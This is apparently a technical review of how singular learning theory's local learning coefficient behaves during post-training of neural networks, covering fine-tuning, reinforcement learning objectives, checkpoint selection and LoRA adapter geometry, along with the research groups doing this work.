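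Vaintrob's main example, approximating a weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones, resembles LoRA. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction when some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real weight matrices, most singular values instead follow a power law, roughly i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth value is still about 6% of the first, and no gap separates large values from small ones. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gets the free energy wrong even to first order. The post leaves out much of the mathematics, and LoRA adds a low-rank product to a frozen matrix instead of replacing the matrix, so the example is only suggestive. It does match a weakness of the estimator, whose count of constrained directions depends on the sampler settings when no gap separates large curvatures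 from small ones.

Vaintrob still admires the experiments. On this account, λ̂ is a useful physical quantity, like a heat capacity, and researchers should report it as one without claiming that singularities explain it. λ̂ would then be easier to use in post-training, because its use wouldn't depend on a theorem about λ, but researchers would lose the main reason for preferring it to other measurements.

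Skalse rejects the objection that gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, arguing that it behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet replied that he probably sees a bigger gap between the two than Skalse does. Another commenter pointed out that small networks sometimes memorize an arithmetic task when they could have learned a general solution, and argued that explaining this requires distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian inference. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) answers the objection most directly, modeling the long-run behavior of gradient descent as a tempered posterior restricted to the regions that training can reach.

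Simpler measurements might also be enough. A developer who wants to know when a model gains an ability can test for that ability at each checkpoint, and at the end of training the Hessian trace ranked attention heads much as the LLC did. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) provides partial evidence against simpler measurements. It compares susceptibilities from posterior sampling with a version that perturbs the weights with Gaussian noise, and calls the noise version "in many ways inferior" because it gives similar readings for different parts of the network. But the comparison concerns susceptibilities rather than the LLC, and a good curvature estimate would be a stronger baseline than random noise.

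### Who does the work

Most of this research comes from Timaeus, an organization that applies singular learning theory to AI alignment. Four of the five people who wrote the reinforcement learning paper work there. Four of the eight who wrote *You Are What You Eat* worked there at the time, and a fifth, Murfet, joined later.

In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team founded Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and Murfet and Hoogland belong to the founding team. The founders want reasons to expect that good behavior in tests will continue outside them, and they want those reasons before anyone trains a superintelligent system. Singular learning theory is one of several bets, and they say each could fail. They think the theory might reveal the "knobs", meaning when to intervene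 in training, but not how to set them. They hope a better understanding of deep learning will improve post-training in the near term, and they don't aim to prove safety guarantees for neural networks.

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

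The money makes larger experiments likely, but it doesn't provide independent replication. LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings, so a group whose members share code and habits could get consistent results that others wouldn't reproduce. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, subject to a review for possible misuse, and has a small budget for outside grants, which could pay for replications.

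Some work already comes from other groups, including the LoRA analysis from Imperial College and Hennick and De Baerdemacker's study of gradient descent. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) applies the LLC estimator to networks trained to satisfy physical equations. None of these studies repeats a Timaeus experiment on post-training. In a convincing replication, another group would choose its own sampler settings without seeing the original curves and find the same changes at the same checkpoints.

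### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

- What function does the estimate measure? A fine-tuned model has one λ for its new loss and another for the pretraining loss, if it is near a minimum of each.
- Does the free energy theorem extend to that function? Supporters point to the reinforcement learning result, and the cautious point to its conditions.
- Does gradient training follow the theorem? A correct account of Bayesian learning could still be a poor guide to a short fine-tuning run.
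- Are there stages to detect? If post-training consists of many small, overlapping adjustments, the LLC curve may have no meaningful plateaus.
- Is the estimate accurate? In a large language model there is no known true value, and a poorly tuned sampler can produce a smooth and convincing curve.

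## Which function is measured when the data and the objective change

The volume law describes how a loss behaves near a set of parameters, so λ depends on both the parameters and the loss. In a regular model λ equals d/2 whatever the data, but in a singular model it also depends on the data distribution, as Lau and colleagues point out. This rarely causes confusion in pretraining, because there is only one loss. By the end of post-training, however, a model has been trained on at least two or three losses, so a curve of "the LLC" over the whole pipeline can't be interpreted without knowing which loss each point refers to.

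Wang and colleagues measured the LLCs of the same second-layer heads in a small transformer on ordinary text and on computer code. The multigram heads had lower LLCs on code, where their word sequences are rare, while the induction heads had higher ones, because code constantly repeats variable names and syntax. The weights were identical in both measurements, so the differences came from the choice of data, and neither set of values is the correct one.

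### Changing only the data mixture

Suppose a network has two parameters. The parameter a affects only its loss on code, b affects only its loss on prose, and the best value of each is zero. If a fraction q of the data is code, the loss is

L(a,b) = q a² + (1−q) b².

For every q strictly between 0 and 1, both parameters matter and λ = 1. At q = 0, a is free and λ = 1/2.

The estimator behaves differently. The curvatures are 2q and 2(1−q), and the formula for a quadratic loss, with τ = nβ and r² = 1/γ as before, gives these values:

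| Share of code, q | True λ | Estimate at τr² = 100 | Estimate at τr² = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At τr² = 100, cutting the share of code from 50% to 1% lowers the estimate by 0.16, although the weights and the true λ stay the same. The true λ changes only when the data contain no code at all, which leaves the parameter a completely unconstrained. A researcher who saw only these estimates might conclude that the network had become simpler.

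Ji and colleagues take the loss to be the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which is never negative on any input. With this loss, they show that changing the data does not change λ if the new distribution makes every input more or less likely by at most a fixed factor, because the loss under each distribution is then at most a constant times the loss under the other. They add that estimates at finite settings can still differ.

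Fine-tuning sets often break this condition because they leave out whole kinds of text. A direction can then become free, as in the last row of the table, or be constrained more weakly. For example, the loss q a² + (1−q) a⁴ has λ = 1/2 when q > 0 but λ = 1/4 when q = 0. A lower λ on a narrow dataset may therefore mean only that the dataset doesn't cover some of the model's skills.

The sampler can also be insensitive to patterns in the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) compares two SGLD chains that receive the same random noise, one using gradients from the full data distribution and the other from a simplified version. If the two gradients nearly agree throughout the region that the chains explore, the chains stay close together with high probability. Patterns too rare to affect the gradient noticeably then have little effect on the estimate. Raising β can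 increase their effect, as it does for the rare code skill in the last column of the table.

Even the way a program averages the loss can affect the estimate of λ. Supervised fine-tuning usually scores only the response tokens. If the prompt tokens contribute zero but still count in the denominator, longer prompts shrink the loss and its curvature in every direction. Ji and colleagues note the same effect in their bracket-matching task, where only closing brackets contribute to the loss. Rescaling the loss by a constant in this way changes the estimate but not λ itself.

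### When the checkpoint is not a minimum

A pretrained model is not at a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, since fine-tuning can still lower it. The sampler can therefore find nearby parameters with lower loss and return a negative estimate of the local learning coefficient.

Ji and colleagues work out a simple case exactly. The loss is ½(u − b)² and the checkpoint sits at u = 0, a distance b from the minimum. When localization is weak, the estimate is close to

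1/2 − nβ × b²/2.

The 1/2 is the correct coefficient, and b²/2 is how much the loss would fall if the checkpoint moved to the minimum. In a quadratic basin with many parameters, the estimate is likewise roughly half the number of constrained directions, minus nβ times the corresponding decrease in loss.

That second term can be large. With 10,000 demonstrations and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 1,090. If the chain can lower the fine-tuning loss by 0.5, the estimate at the start of fine-tuning is about 540 too low. As training closes this gap in loss, the estimate rises by about 540 even if the number of constrained directions never changes. A rising LLC curve during fine-tuning could therefore be due entirely to the model approaching a minimum.

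Stronger localization keeps the chain near the checkpoint, but it doesn't remove the error. In the same example, a very large γ turns the estimate into roughly (nβ/γ)(1/2 − nβb²). This shrinks towards zero as γ grows, and becomes negative at a smaller b than before. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout pretraining with strong localization, but stability alone doesn't show that an estimate is right.

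*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates in a very small network. At solutions with high loss, a badly chosen step size let the sampler jump to a solution with lower loss. To get usable values, the researchers tuned the step size for each group of solutions, ran ten chains from each solution, and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. That filter works when a few chains escape from a real minimum, but at the start of fine-tuning it might discard every chain.

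Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Elliott and colleagues warn that the sampler can train the agent, especially with weak localization, a large nβ and a small step size. It can instead move to policies no better than a generic one when the step size is large and nβ is small. Regret is bounded, so it provides little information about the local geometry once performance is that poor, whereas cross-entropy keeps growing as predictions get worse.

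Ordinary training can involve a milder mismatch. In some of their image-classifier experiments, Lau and colleagues trained with a penalty on the squared weights but left it out of the loss they gave the sampler, so the sampler measured a different function from the one training was minimizing.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* suggests why estimates away from a minimum can still be sensible. A checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns it has already learned, and the other patterns may barely affect the sampler. This is plausible for pretraining, where the unlearned patterns tend to be rare, but less convincing at the start of fine-tuning, where unlearned patterns such as the response format can appear in every example.

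### Three ways to choose the function

One remedy is to use the same evaluation loss for every checkpoint, so that any change in the estimate comes from the weights or from sampling error. Pretraining text can show that fine-tuning has disturbed older abilities, but it may miss a new skill that the text never calls for. If the data come from the final stage instead, the estimate can reflect the new skill but may miss changes to older abilities. The checkpoints in a long pipeline are also unlikely to all be near a minimum of the same loss, so the error from recoverable loss will vary along the curve. Elliott and colleagues could avoid much of this in their gridworld because their training settings all shared the same optimal policies.

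Another remedy is to use each stage's own loss. This fits the theory best, since the checkpoint at the end of a stage has at least been trained towards a minimum of that loss. It suits questions about development within a stage, but between stages the curve can jump even though the weights have not changed, as in the mixture example. The units also change, from nats per token for supervised losses to units of reward for regret, and multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the sampler as multiplying nβ by ten. Researchers can measure the size of the jump by estimating the coefficient at the boundary checkpoint with both losses.

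The remaining option is to measure how far the perturbed model's predictions differ from the checkpoint's. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the behavioral loss. They define it as the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs on the training inputs, and suggest the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for language models. The loss is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of its own behavioral loss. Ji and colleagues use the KL version for the same reason in their study of Pythia-1B.

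The behavioral loss also distinguishes between functions that have the same training loss. If a change to the weights improves some answers and worsens others by the same total amount, the behavioral loss changes while the training loss stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the behavioral λ must be at least as large as the λ of the training loss. This inequality fails in some cases where the model can't fit its targets. For example, if a model outputs w² and its target is −1, its squared error is lowest at w = 0. Near that point, the squared error exceeds its minimum by about 2w², which gives λ = 1/2, while the behavioral loss is w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4.

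They also propose measuring the exponent at a chosen loss scale instead of in the limit of zero loss, so that tiny differences between functions don't count. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c small, the exponent is about 1/4 at large scales and 1/2 at small ones. It changes around a loss of c⁴, where the two terms are equal (the paper gives c^(1/4)). How to choose the scale for a real network is an open problem.

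*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses the same kind of neighborhood but estimates its volume instead of the exponent. For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, it estimates that a network drawn from the initialization distribution has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of being within 0.01 nats of the trained one. The method needs inputs but no labels, and it works far from a minimum without a localization term. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that the link to the training loss is looser.

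That looser link is the main drawback of using the checkpoint's own predictions. Misfit is zero at every checkpoint by construction, so researchers can't use this loss in the free energy formula to predict which of two checkpoints a learner would prefer. The measurement also doesn't show whether the model's answers are good, because a model that is confidently wrong can constrain its weights as tightly as one that is right. The inputs still need to stay fixed, because the data change again if researchers measure the divergence on responses that each checkpoint writes itself.

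Reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain of its answers, which can lower the estimate of λ even if the model's internal structure is no simpler. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1−p, the curvature of the divergence with respect to the log-odds is p(1−p). At τr² = 100, the log-odds parameter contributes 0.48 to the estimate when p = 0.5 but only 0.25 when p = 0.99, although the true λ is 1/2 in both cases.

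For a pipeline with several stages, the behavioral loss on a fixed set of inputs is probably the best default, since it avoids negative estimates and means the same thing after every stage. A fixed task loss is also useful because it can show whether the change helped.

### Which reinforcement learning objectives stay fixed

The objective can stay the same while the data change. Expected return is an average over the responses that a model with weights w would produce, so with fixed prompts and a fixed reward, it depends only on w. Training draws new responses after each update, but these are new samples for estimating the same function. Elliott and colleagues reweight old trajectories to estimate it.

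Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started:

J(w) = expected reward − κ KL(π_w ‖ π_ref).

Here π_w is the policy (the probabilities that the model assigns to responses), π_ref is the reference policy, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. If the prompts, reward, reference and κ stay fixed, J is a fixed function. The policy π* that maximizes J is proportional to π_ref exp(reward/κ), and J falls short of its maximum by exactly κ KL(π_w ‖ π*). This gap is never negative and equals zero only at π*, so it has a λ under the volume law if the network can represent π* and depends analytically on its weights. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs against the same kind of reference, also has a fixed loss if its pairs and reference don't change.

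Even a fixed function needs its own free energy theorem. The main theorem of Elliott and colleagues covers returns that depend only on the trajectory. The KL penalty in J also depends on the weights, so the theorem doesn't cover J as it stands.

If developers periodically replace the reference with the current model, the objective changes each time. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and κ = 1. The optimal policy then chooses the better response 73% of the time. If training reaches the optimum in every round and the developers make it the next reference, this rises to 99.3% by the fifth round, the same as for a single round with κ = 0.2. Each round has its own function and its own minimum, so a single λ can't describe the whole process.

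*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which replaces its objective much more often. PPO collects a batch of actions from the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. During the updates on that batch, it multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. PPO then collects a new batch, resets every ratio to 1 and optimizes a new objective.

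With accurate advantages, the first update on each batch points in the direction that increases expected return. Later updates on the same batch follow the clipped objective, which is defined relative to the policy that collected the batch. The full sequence of updates need not descend any single function. The clipped objective is also a poor choice for the sampler, because the policy that collected the batch is usually not at that objective's optimum; if it were, training on that batch would stop.

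Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), samples several responses to each prompt. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty. Its iterative version replaces the reference model at the start of each round.

GRPO does follow the gradient of a fixed function in a simplified case where each answer is right or wrong, groups are large, responses have equal length, each batch gets one update, and there is no KL penalty. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p, the average update is the gradient of p, divided by √(p(1−p)). This equals the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO does gradient ascent on the average of that function over the prompts.

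Even so, λ differs from its value for expected reward. Near p = 1, the new function falls short of its maximum by about 2√(1−p), while the regret is 1−p. Keeping the new gap below ε therefore means keeping the regret below about ε²/4. For a finite set of prompts that the network can answer perfectly, this makes λ twice as large under the new function, even though both functions have exactly the same best policies.

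Without the KL penalty, the full clipped objective can have a λ of 0 even at a checkpoint where most large changes to the weights would ruin the model's answers. This happens when the checkpoint answers every prompt correctly. All the responses in a group then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero, and the objective built from those samples is zero for any setting of the weights. With the penalty included, it is the only term left, and if GRPO has just replaced the reference with this checkpoint, it measures divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions.

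## Supervised fine-tuning: choosing checkpoints and the geometry of low-rank adapters

Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples has a likelihood loss that does not change during training, so the free energy formula applies about as directly as in pretraining. Researchers have used singular learning theory to predict which pretrained checkpoint will adapt best to a new task, and to work out how complex a LoRA adapter is inside a particular network. Neither line of work tracks how λ changes during a fine-tuning run.

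### Free energy as a guide to adaptability

Two checkpoints can have nearly the same pretraining loss and still differ in how well they fine-tune. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2025) proposes picking the checkpoint with the highest concentration of good solutions to the new task around it. The paper's network has a backbone that turns an input into features and a linear head that turns the features into predictions. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained backbone and attaches a new head.

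Let K¹(w) be the average KL divergence from the new task's true label probabilities to the model's predictions, and let m be the number of fine-tuning examples. The downstream free energy of a checkpoint w* is

F¹ = −log ∫ exp(−mK¹(w)) φ(w) dw.

The integral covers backbone weights within a distance 1/√γ of the checkpoint's, with the head held fixed. For large m it is approximately

F¹ ≈ mK¹(w¹) + λ¹ log m,

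where w¹ is the best parameter in this neighborhood and λ¹ is the learning coefficient of the downstream loss there. The first term is low if a good solution lies close to the checkpoint, and the second is low if the weights don't need to be set precisely to reach it.

Because the misfit is measured at w¹, the checkpoint doesn't have to be a minimum of the new loss. But if w¹ lies on the edge of the neighborhood and the loss is still falling beyond it, λ¹ reflects where the researcher drew the edge more than it reflects the network. For example, if a loss falls steadily across a disc, the region within ε of the lowest value is a thin cap with an area proportional to ε^(3/2). The exponent is therefore 3/2, compared with 1 for an ordinary minimum with two fully constrained parameters.

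Developers often don't know the downstream task during pretraining, so Munn and Wei also define a pretraining free energy. It uses the same neighborhood but the pretraining loss K⁰ and the n pretraining examples, and it is approximately nβK⁰(w*) + λ⁰ log n. Their main theoretical result, Proposition 5.1, connects the two. It assumes that w* is a local minimum of the pretraining loss, that λ¹ ≤ λ⁰, and that no example is more than M times as likely in the new data as in the pretraining data, for some finite M. Then

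K¹(w¹) + λ¹ (log m)/m ≤ M K⁰(w*) + D + λ⁰ (log m)/m.

The left side is the downstream free energy per example. D measures how much the labels for a given input have changed, and it is the same for every checkpoint. A checkpoint with a low pretraining loss and a low λ⁰ therefore has a low upper bound on its downstream free energy.

Under this criterion, a checkpoint with a higher pretraining loss can be the better choice. Suppose its loss is 0.01 higher than another checkpoint's but its λ⁰ is 100 lower. With M = 1, it has the better bound for fine-tuning sets of up to about 117,000 examples. With M = 10, that limit falls to about 9,100, because a larger shift in the data gives the pretraining loss more weight. The bound may be loose, so the two checkpoints could rank differently by the downstream free energy itself.

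### Where the bound fails

K¹ equals D plus an average over the pretraining data, with each example weighted by how much more likely it is in the new data. The proof then replaces every weight with the maximum, M. This is valid if only the inputs change, because the KL divergence at each input can't be negative. If the labels change too, some of the averaged terms can be negative, and the step can fail.

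A two-label task shows this. In pretraining both labels are equally likely, in the new task the first label is always correct, and the checkpoint gives the first label a probability of 0.4. Then M = 2, K⁰ is about 0.020 and D is about 0.693, so M K⁰ + D is about 0.73. But K¹ at the checkpoint is about 0.92, which is larger. If no nearby parameter has a lower K¹, the proposition's inequality also fails once m is large. The proposition therefore needs a further condition, such as that labels depend on the input in the same way in pretraining and in the new task. Instruction tuning violates that condition by design, since it trains the model to respond to a prompt differently from the way web text would continue it.

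M can also be enormous for language models. Suppose the demonstrations are 200 tokens long and each token is, on average, 0.5 nats more likely in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining text. Then M is at least e^100, or about 10^43, and the bound is useless unless the pretraining loss K⁰ is almost exactly zero. M is infinite if the fine-tuning data include anything absent from the pretraining data. Munn and Wei give the example of a model pretrained on pictures of horses and fine-tuned on pictures of cars.

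The assumption λ¹ ≤ λ⁰ follows from a finite M if only the inputs change and the model fits the labels exactly, because any parameter with a small pretraining loss then also has a small downstream loss. But a new task can depend on weights that barely mattered in pretraining, in which case λ¹ may be higher than λ⁰.

Munn and Wei show that the downstream free energy bounds the expected test error of a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior. That error is about K¹(w¹) + λ¹/m. For a single network drawn from the posterior, the error includes another positive term, the singular fluctuation, which the free energy criterion doesn't control. They have no such guarantee for ordinary gradient descent, so a low free energy doesn't guarantee good fine-tuning, and the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments.

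### Tests on image classifiers

Munn and Wei trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 64 classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-FS dataset, then fine-tuned it on 20 other classes. They used "limited fine-tuning", in which the new head trains normally and the backbone changes much more slowly. In the main test, they fine-tuned for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 for the head and 0.0001 for the backbone. In a second test, they averaged results over 100 tasks, each with five images from each of five classes. They repeated the experiments with VGG-16 on mini-ImageNet and got similar results.

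To estimate the pretraining free energy, they ran the same kind of localized SGLD chain as for the LLC, with β = 1/log n, and averaged the total loss without subtracting the checkpoint's own loss. They varied three pretraining settings one at a time. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with a lower free energy and better accuracy after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss couldn't predict these differences because it often converged to similar values.

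They also compared free energy with geometric complexity, which describes how sharply a network's output varies with its input, and neural collapse, which describes how tightly the features of each class cluster. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Measure on the pretrained model | All 20 new classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.820 | −0.890 |
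| Geometric complexity | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse | −0.632 | −0.188 |

Free energy's advantage is small when fine-tuning data are plentiful but large when they are scarce. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the complexity term matters most when m, the number of fine-tuning examples, is small.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though. The 85 checkpoints come from 17 combinations of settings, each run with five random seeds, so they amount to far fewer than 85 independent tests. The learning rate, batch size and momentum might also improve fine-tuning in some other way and lower the free energy as a side effect. A better test would compare checkpoints trained with the same settings.

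The correlations also don't show that λ is responsible. Free energy combines the loss with λ, and with 38,400 pretraining images a difference of 0.01 in the loss counts as much as a difference of about 36 in λ. Small remaining differences in the loss could therefore account for part of the ranking. Separate correlations for the loss and λ would have settled this.

The comparison omits the trace of the Hessian, although Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that language models with a lower trace do better on downstream tasks. The trace would have been the most useful measure to compare against, because the sampler's settings probably made the estimate depend mainly on steep directions. The chains ran for 3,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, but under the SGLD update rule, a direction with a curvature of 0.1 would need about 14,000 steps to settle.

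The proposition doesn't explain the experiments either. The new classes never appear in pretraining, so if the proposition is taken literally, M is infinite, just as with the horses and cars. Munn and Wei argue that a larger and more diverse pretraining set avoids the problem. That is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but such a set doesn't make M finite.

The results offer at most weak guidance on how to pretrain language models. Munn and Wei used plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. They acknowledge that the free energy is hard to estimate for models with tens of billions of parameters, and suggest adjusting settings known to lower it instead. The method gives one prediction before fine-tuning begins, so it can't detect stages during fine-tuning.

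### A rank-one adapter worked by hand

LoRA adds a trained product BA to a frozen weight matrix W. If W is m × d and the adapter has rank r, then B is m × r, A is r × d, and the adapter has r(m+d) parameters. Many pairs of matrices give the same product. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, by Kamillo Ferry, Anthea Monod and Keisuke Yano, analyzes how this redundancy affects λ.

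The smallest interesting case is a rank-one adapter on a 2 × 2 matrix. B is a column (b₁, b₂) and A is a row (a₁, a₂), so the adapter has four parameters. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between BA and the best possible update, so every entry of BA affects the loss.

If the best update is zero, the loss is (a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²), which is zero when either a or b is zero. If each vector is confined to a disc of radius 1, the volume where the loss is below ε is π²ε(1 + log 1/ε), so the learning coefficient λ is 1, with multiplicity 2.

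If the best update has rank one, with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the four errors are a₁b₁ − 1, b₁a₂, b₂a₁ and b₂a₂. Near a solution a₁ and b₁ can't be zero, so the loss behaves like (a₁b₁ − 1)² + a₂² + b₂². This gives three constraints and leaves one free direction, which scales A up and B down, so λ = 3/2.

The same adapter therefore has λ = 1 or λ = 3/2 depending on the task, and neither value is the 2 obtained by counting parameters. An adapter that starts at zero and learns a rank-one update doesn't go through a small developmental stage in which λ rises from 1 to 3/2, because when the best update has rank one, a zero update isn't a minimum of the loss and so has no λ.

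The example also shows when curvature alone doesn't determine λ. When both vectors are zero, the first loss has zero curvature in every direction, so the formula for a quadratic loss gives 0, although λ = 1. The formula gives the correct λ when only B is zero. LoRA training usually starts at such a point, with B at zero and A random.

If the researcher merges the adapter into W and lets the sampler perturb the four entries of W directly, λ takes a third value. All four entries affect the loss, so λ = 2 for both tasks. Lau and colleagues' guarantee that λ stays the same under a change of coordinates covers only invertible changes, and the map from A and B to BA isn't invertible. An LLC for a LoRA-tuned model is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher reports which parameters the sampler perturbed.

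For larger adapters, Ferry and colleagues use a formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe proved in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with a coefficient matrix of limited rank. If the best update has rank ρ,

λ = ½ min over s of [ρ(m+d−ρ) + s(m−ρ) + (d−ρ−s)(r−ρ−s)],

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to min(d, r) − ρ. When the adapter uses its full rank, this is ½r(m+d−r), or half the parameter count after removing the r² redundant directions. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, the formula gives these values:

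| Best update | λ with a rank-1 adapter | λ with a rank-8 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 384 | 3,064 |
| Rank 1 | 767.5 | 3,446 |
| Rank 8 | cannot be represented | 6,112 |
| Half the parameter count | 768 | 6,144 |

Unused adapter rank raises the local learning coefficient, λ. The same rank-one change to the model has a λ of 767.5 in a rank-1 adapter and 3,446 in a rank-8 adapter, so comparing estimates between runs with different adapter ranks is a poor way to tell which model has learned something more complex.

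### What the rest of the network can hide

In a real network the loss depends on BA only through the layers around it. Let h(x) be the activations that enter the adapted layer on input x, and let g(x) describe how the network's output responds to small changes in the layer's output. To first order, the adapter changes the network's output by

g(x)ᵀ BA h(x).

Ferry and colleagues assume that this approximation is exact, that the network has a single numerical output with Gaussian noise, and that some adapter produces the data. The loss is then ½ sᵀCs, where s is vec(BA minus the best update) and vec stacks the entries of a matrix into one column. The matrix C, which they call the forward-backward covariance, is the average of vec(g hᵀ) vec(g hᵀ)ᵀ over the inputs. A weight change that C maps to zero does not affect the output for any input.

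If C is invertible, every change to the matrix is visible and the formula for reduced-rank regression holds. The formula also holds under the weaker condition that no nonzero matrix of rank r + ρ or lower is invisible, because the difference between BA and the best update has rank at most r + ρ.

When an invisible matrix does have low rank, λ can fall. In the 2 × 2 example with a 1 in the top left corner, the output never depends on the top right entry if h₂ and g₁ are never both nonzero on the same input. The error b₁a₂ then drops out of the loss, the remaining errors can all be zero with any value of a₂, and λ falls from 3/2 to 1. If the bottom left entry is invisible too, the loss becomes (a₁b₁ − 1)² + a₂²b₂². λ stays at 1 because the product a₂b₂ still has to vanish, but the multiplicity rises to 2.

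Ferry and colleagues generalize this to bounds on λ. At a solution where A, B and BA all have rank ρ, let κ be the number of independent first-order changes to BA that are invisible. Then λ is at least ½[ρ(m+d−ρ) − κ] and at most its reduced-rank value minus κ/4. In the example, the first invisible entry gives κ = 1, so λ lies between 1 and 5/4. With both entries invisible, κ = 2 and λ lies between 1/2 and 1.

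Invisible changes also create solutions far from the intended one. Any adapter whose product differs from the best update by an invisible matrix fits equally well, and its product may have a different rank. For a Bayesian learner free to use the whole parameter space, the most degenerate of these solutions determines the free energy. Ferry and colleagues give an example in which a rank-2 adapter is applied to a 3 × 3 matrix and the best update has rank one. The updates that fit equally well form three planes. Two planes cross at the intended update, where λ = 3 and the multiplicity is 2. All three cross at a different update of rank two, where λ is also 3 but the multiplicity is 3.

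So a solution of a different rank can determine the global value, but in this example only the multiplicity changes. With 10,000 examples, the other solution's free energy is lower by only about 2.2. An LLC estimate at the fitted adapter wouldn't reveal such a solution, because the estimate is local.

### Estimates in fitted adapters

Ferry and colleagues also change how λ is estimated. In theory, the average total loss under the sampler is roughly a constant plus λ/β, so plotting it against 1/β gives a line with slope λ. Earlier methods fit a straight line, but in practice the points curve, so the fitted slope depends on which temperatures are included. Ferry and colleagues instead fit a parabola and take its slope at β = 1/log n. They sample at 12 temperatures and fit only those within a factor of four of this value. Their sampler also accepts or rejects each proposed step, which removes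 the error caused by SGLD's finite step size.

The slope estimate could help with fine-tuning because it doesn't use the checkpoint's own loss, which causes the usual estimator's error away from a minimum. In a quadratic basin with weak localization, this error cancels almost completely, but the estimate then describes the nearby minimum the sampler has found rather than the checkpoint. The cancellation is less reliable with strong localization. Ferry and colleagues measured adapters only after fitting them, so they didn't test this use.

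The first experiment used features from a frozen, randomly initialized ReLU network and generated targets from a known low-rank update. When a rank-2 adapter had to learn a rank-2 update, all the estimators agreed with a prediction from curvature alone. Their values were below the reduced-rank formula, and the gap grew in deeper layers. When a rank-8 adapter had to learn a rank-1 update, the estimates were far above the curvature prediction but still below the formula. For a 12 × 12 layer with everything visible, the formula gives 44, while curvature at the true update, with the spare rank set to zero, accounts for only 11.5. This is one of the clearest cases in which λ measures something that curvature misses, and oversized adapters are common in practice.

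In the second experiment, Ferry and colleagues pretrained a four-layer perceptron and a two-block transformer on upright images of handwritten digits, then fitted a rank-8 adapter to one module at a time, using 500 images rotated by 25 degrees. All the LLC estimates were far below the full-rank formula, and in the perceptron they fell from the first layer to the last. The perceptron's covariance C had many eigenvalues of exactly zero. In the transformer, the eigenvalues declined smoothly over many orders of magnitude, which is awkward for the LLC because there is no gap between visible and invisible directions.

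This experiment also checked the linear approximation. Early in fine-tuning, the approximation's error was small relative to the change in the output. It then grew steadily, faster in some layers than in others, until it was about as large as that change. Ferry and colleagues conclude that their theory describes the geometry near the pretrained model but not the whole course of fine-tuning.

The last experiment used RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers, on the task of rating how similar two sentences are. The researchers replaced the model with its linear approximation and fitted a rank-8 adapter to one attention projection at a time, using 512 sentence pairs. The estimates varied strongly between layers, and all were below 256, whereas the full-rank formula gives 6,112.

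Most of that gap probably comes from the small dataset. Each sentence pair adds one squared error to the loss and can raise λ by at most 1/2, so with 512 pairs λ is at most 256. With B fixed, the 512 pairs also impose at most 512 linear conditions on the 768 entries of a rank-one A, which leaves at least 256 invisible directions. The layer-by-layer differences are still informative, but the experiment doesn't show how far λ would fall below the formula's value with unlimited data. Small fine-tuning sets are common, so this limit would affect many real applications.

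### The missing fine-tuning curve

No published study appears to have tracked the LLC while fine-tuning a language model, even for runs in which behavior changes abruptly. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues listed applications to small transformers, Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion, but none that measured the LLC at successive fine-tuning checkpoints.

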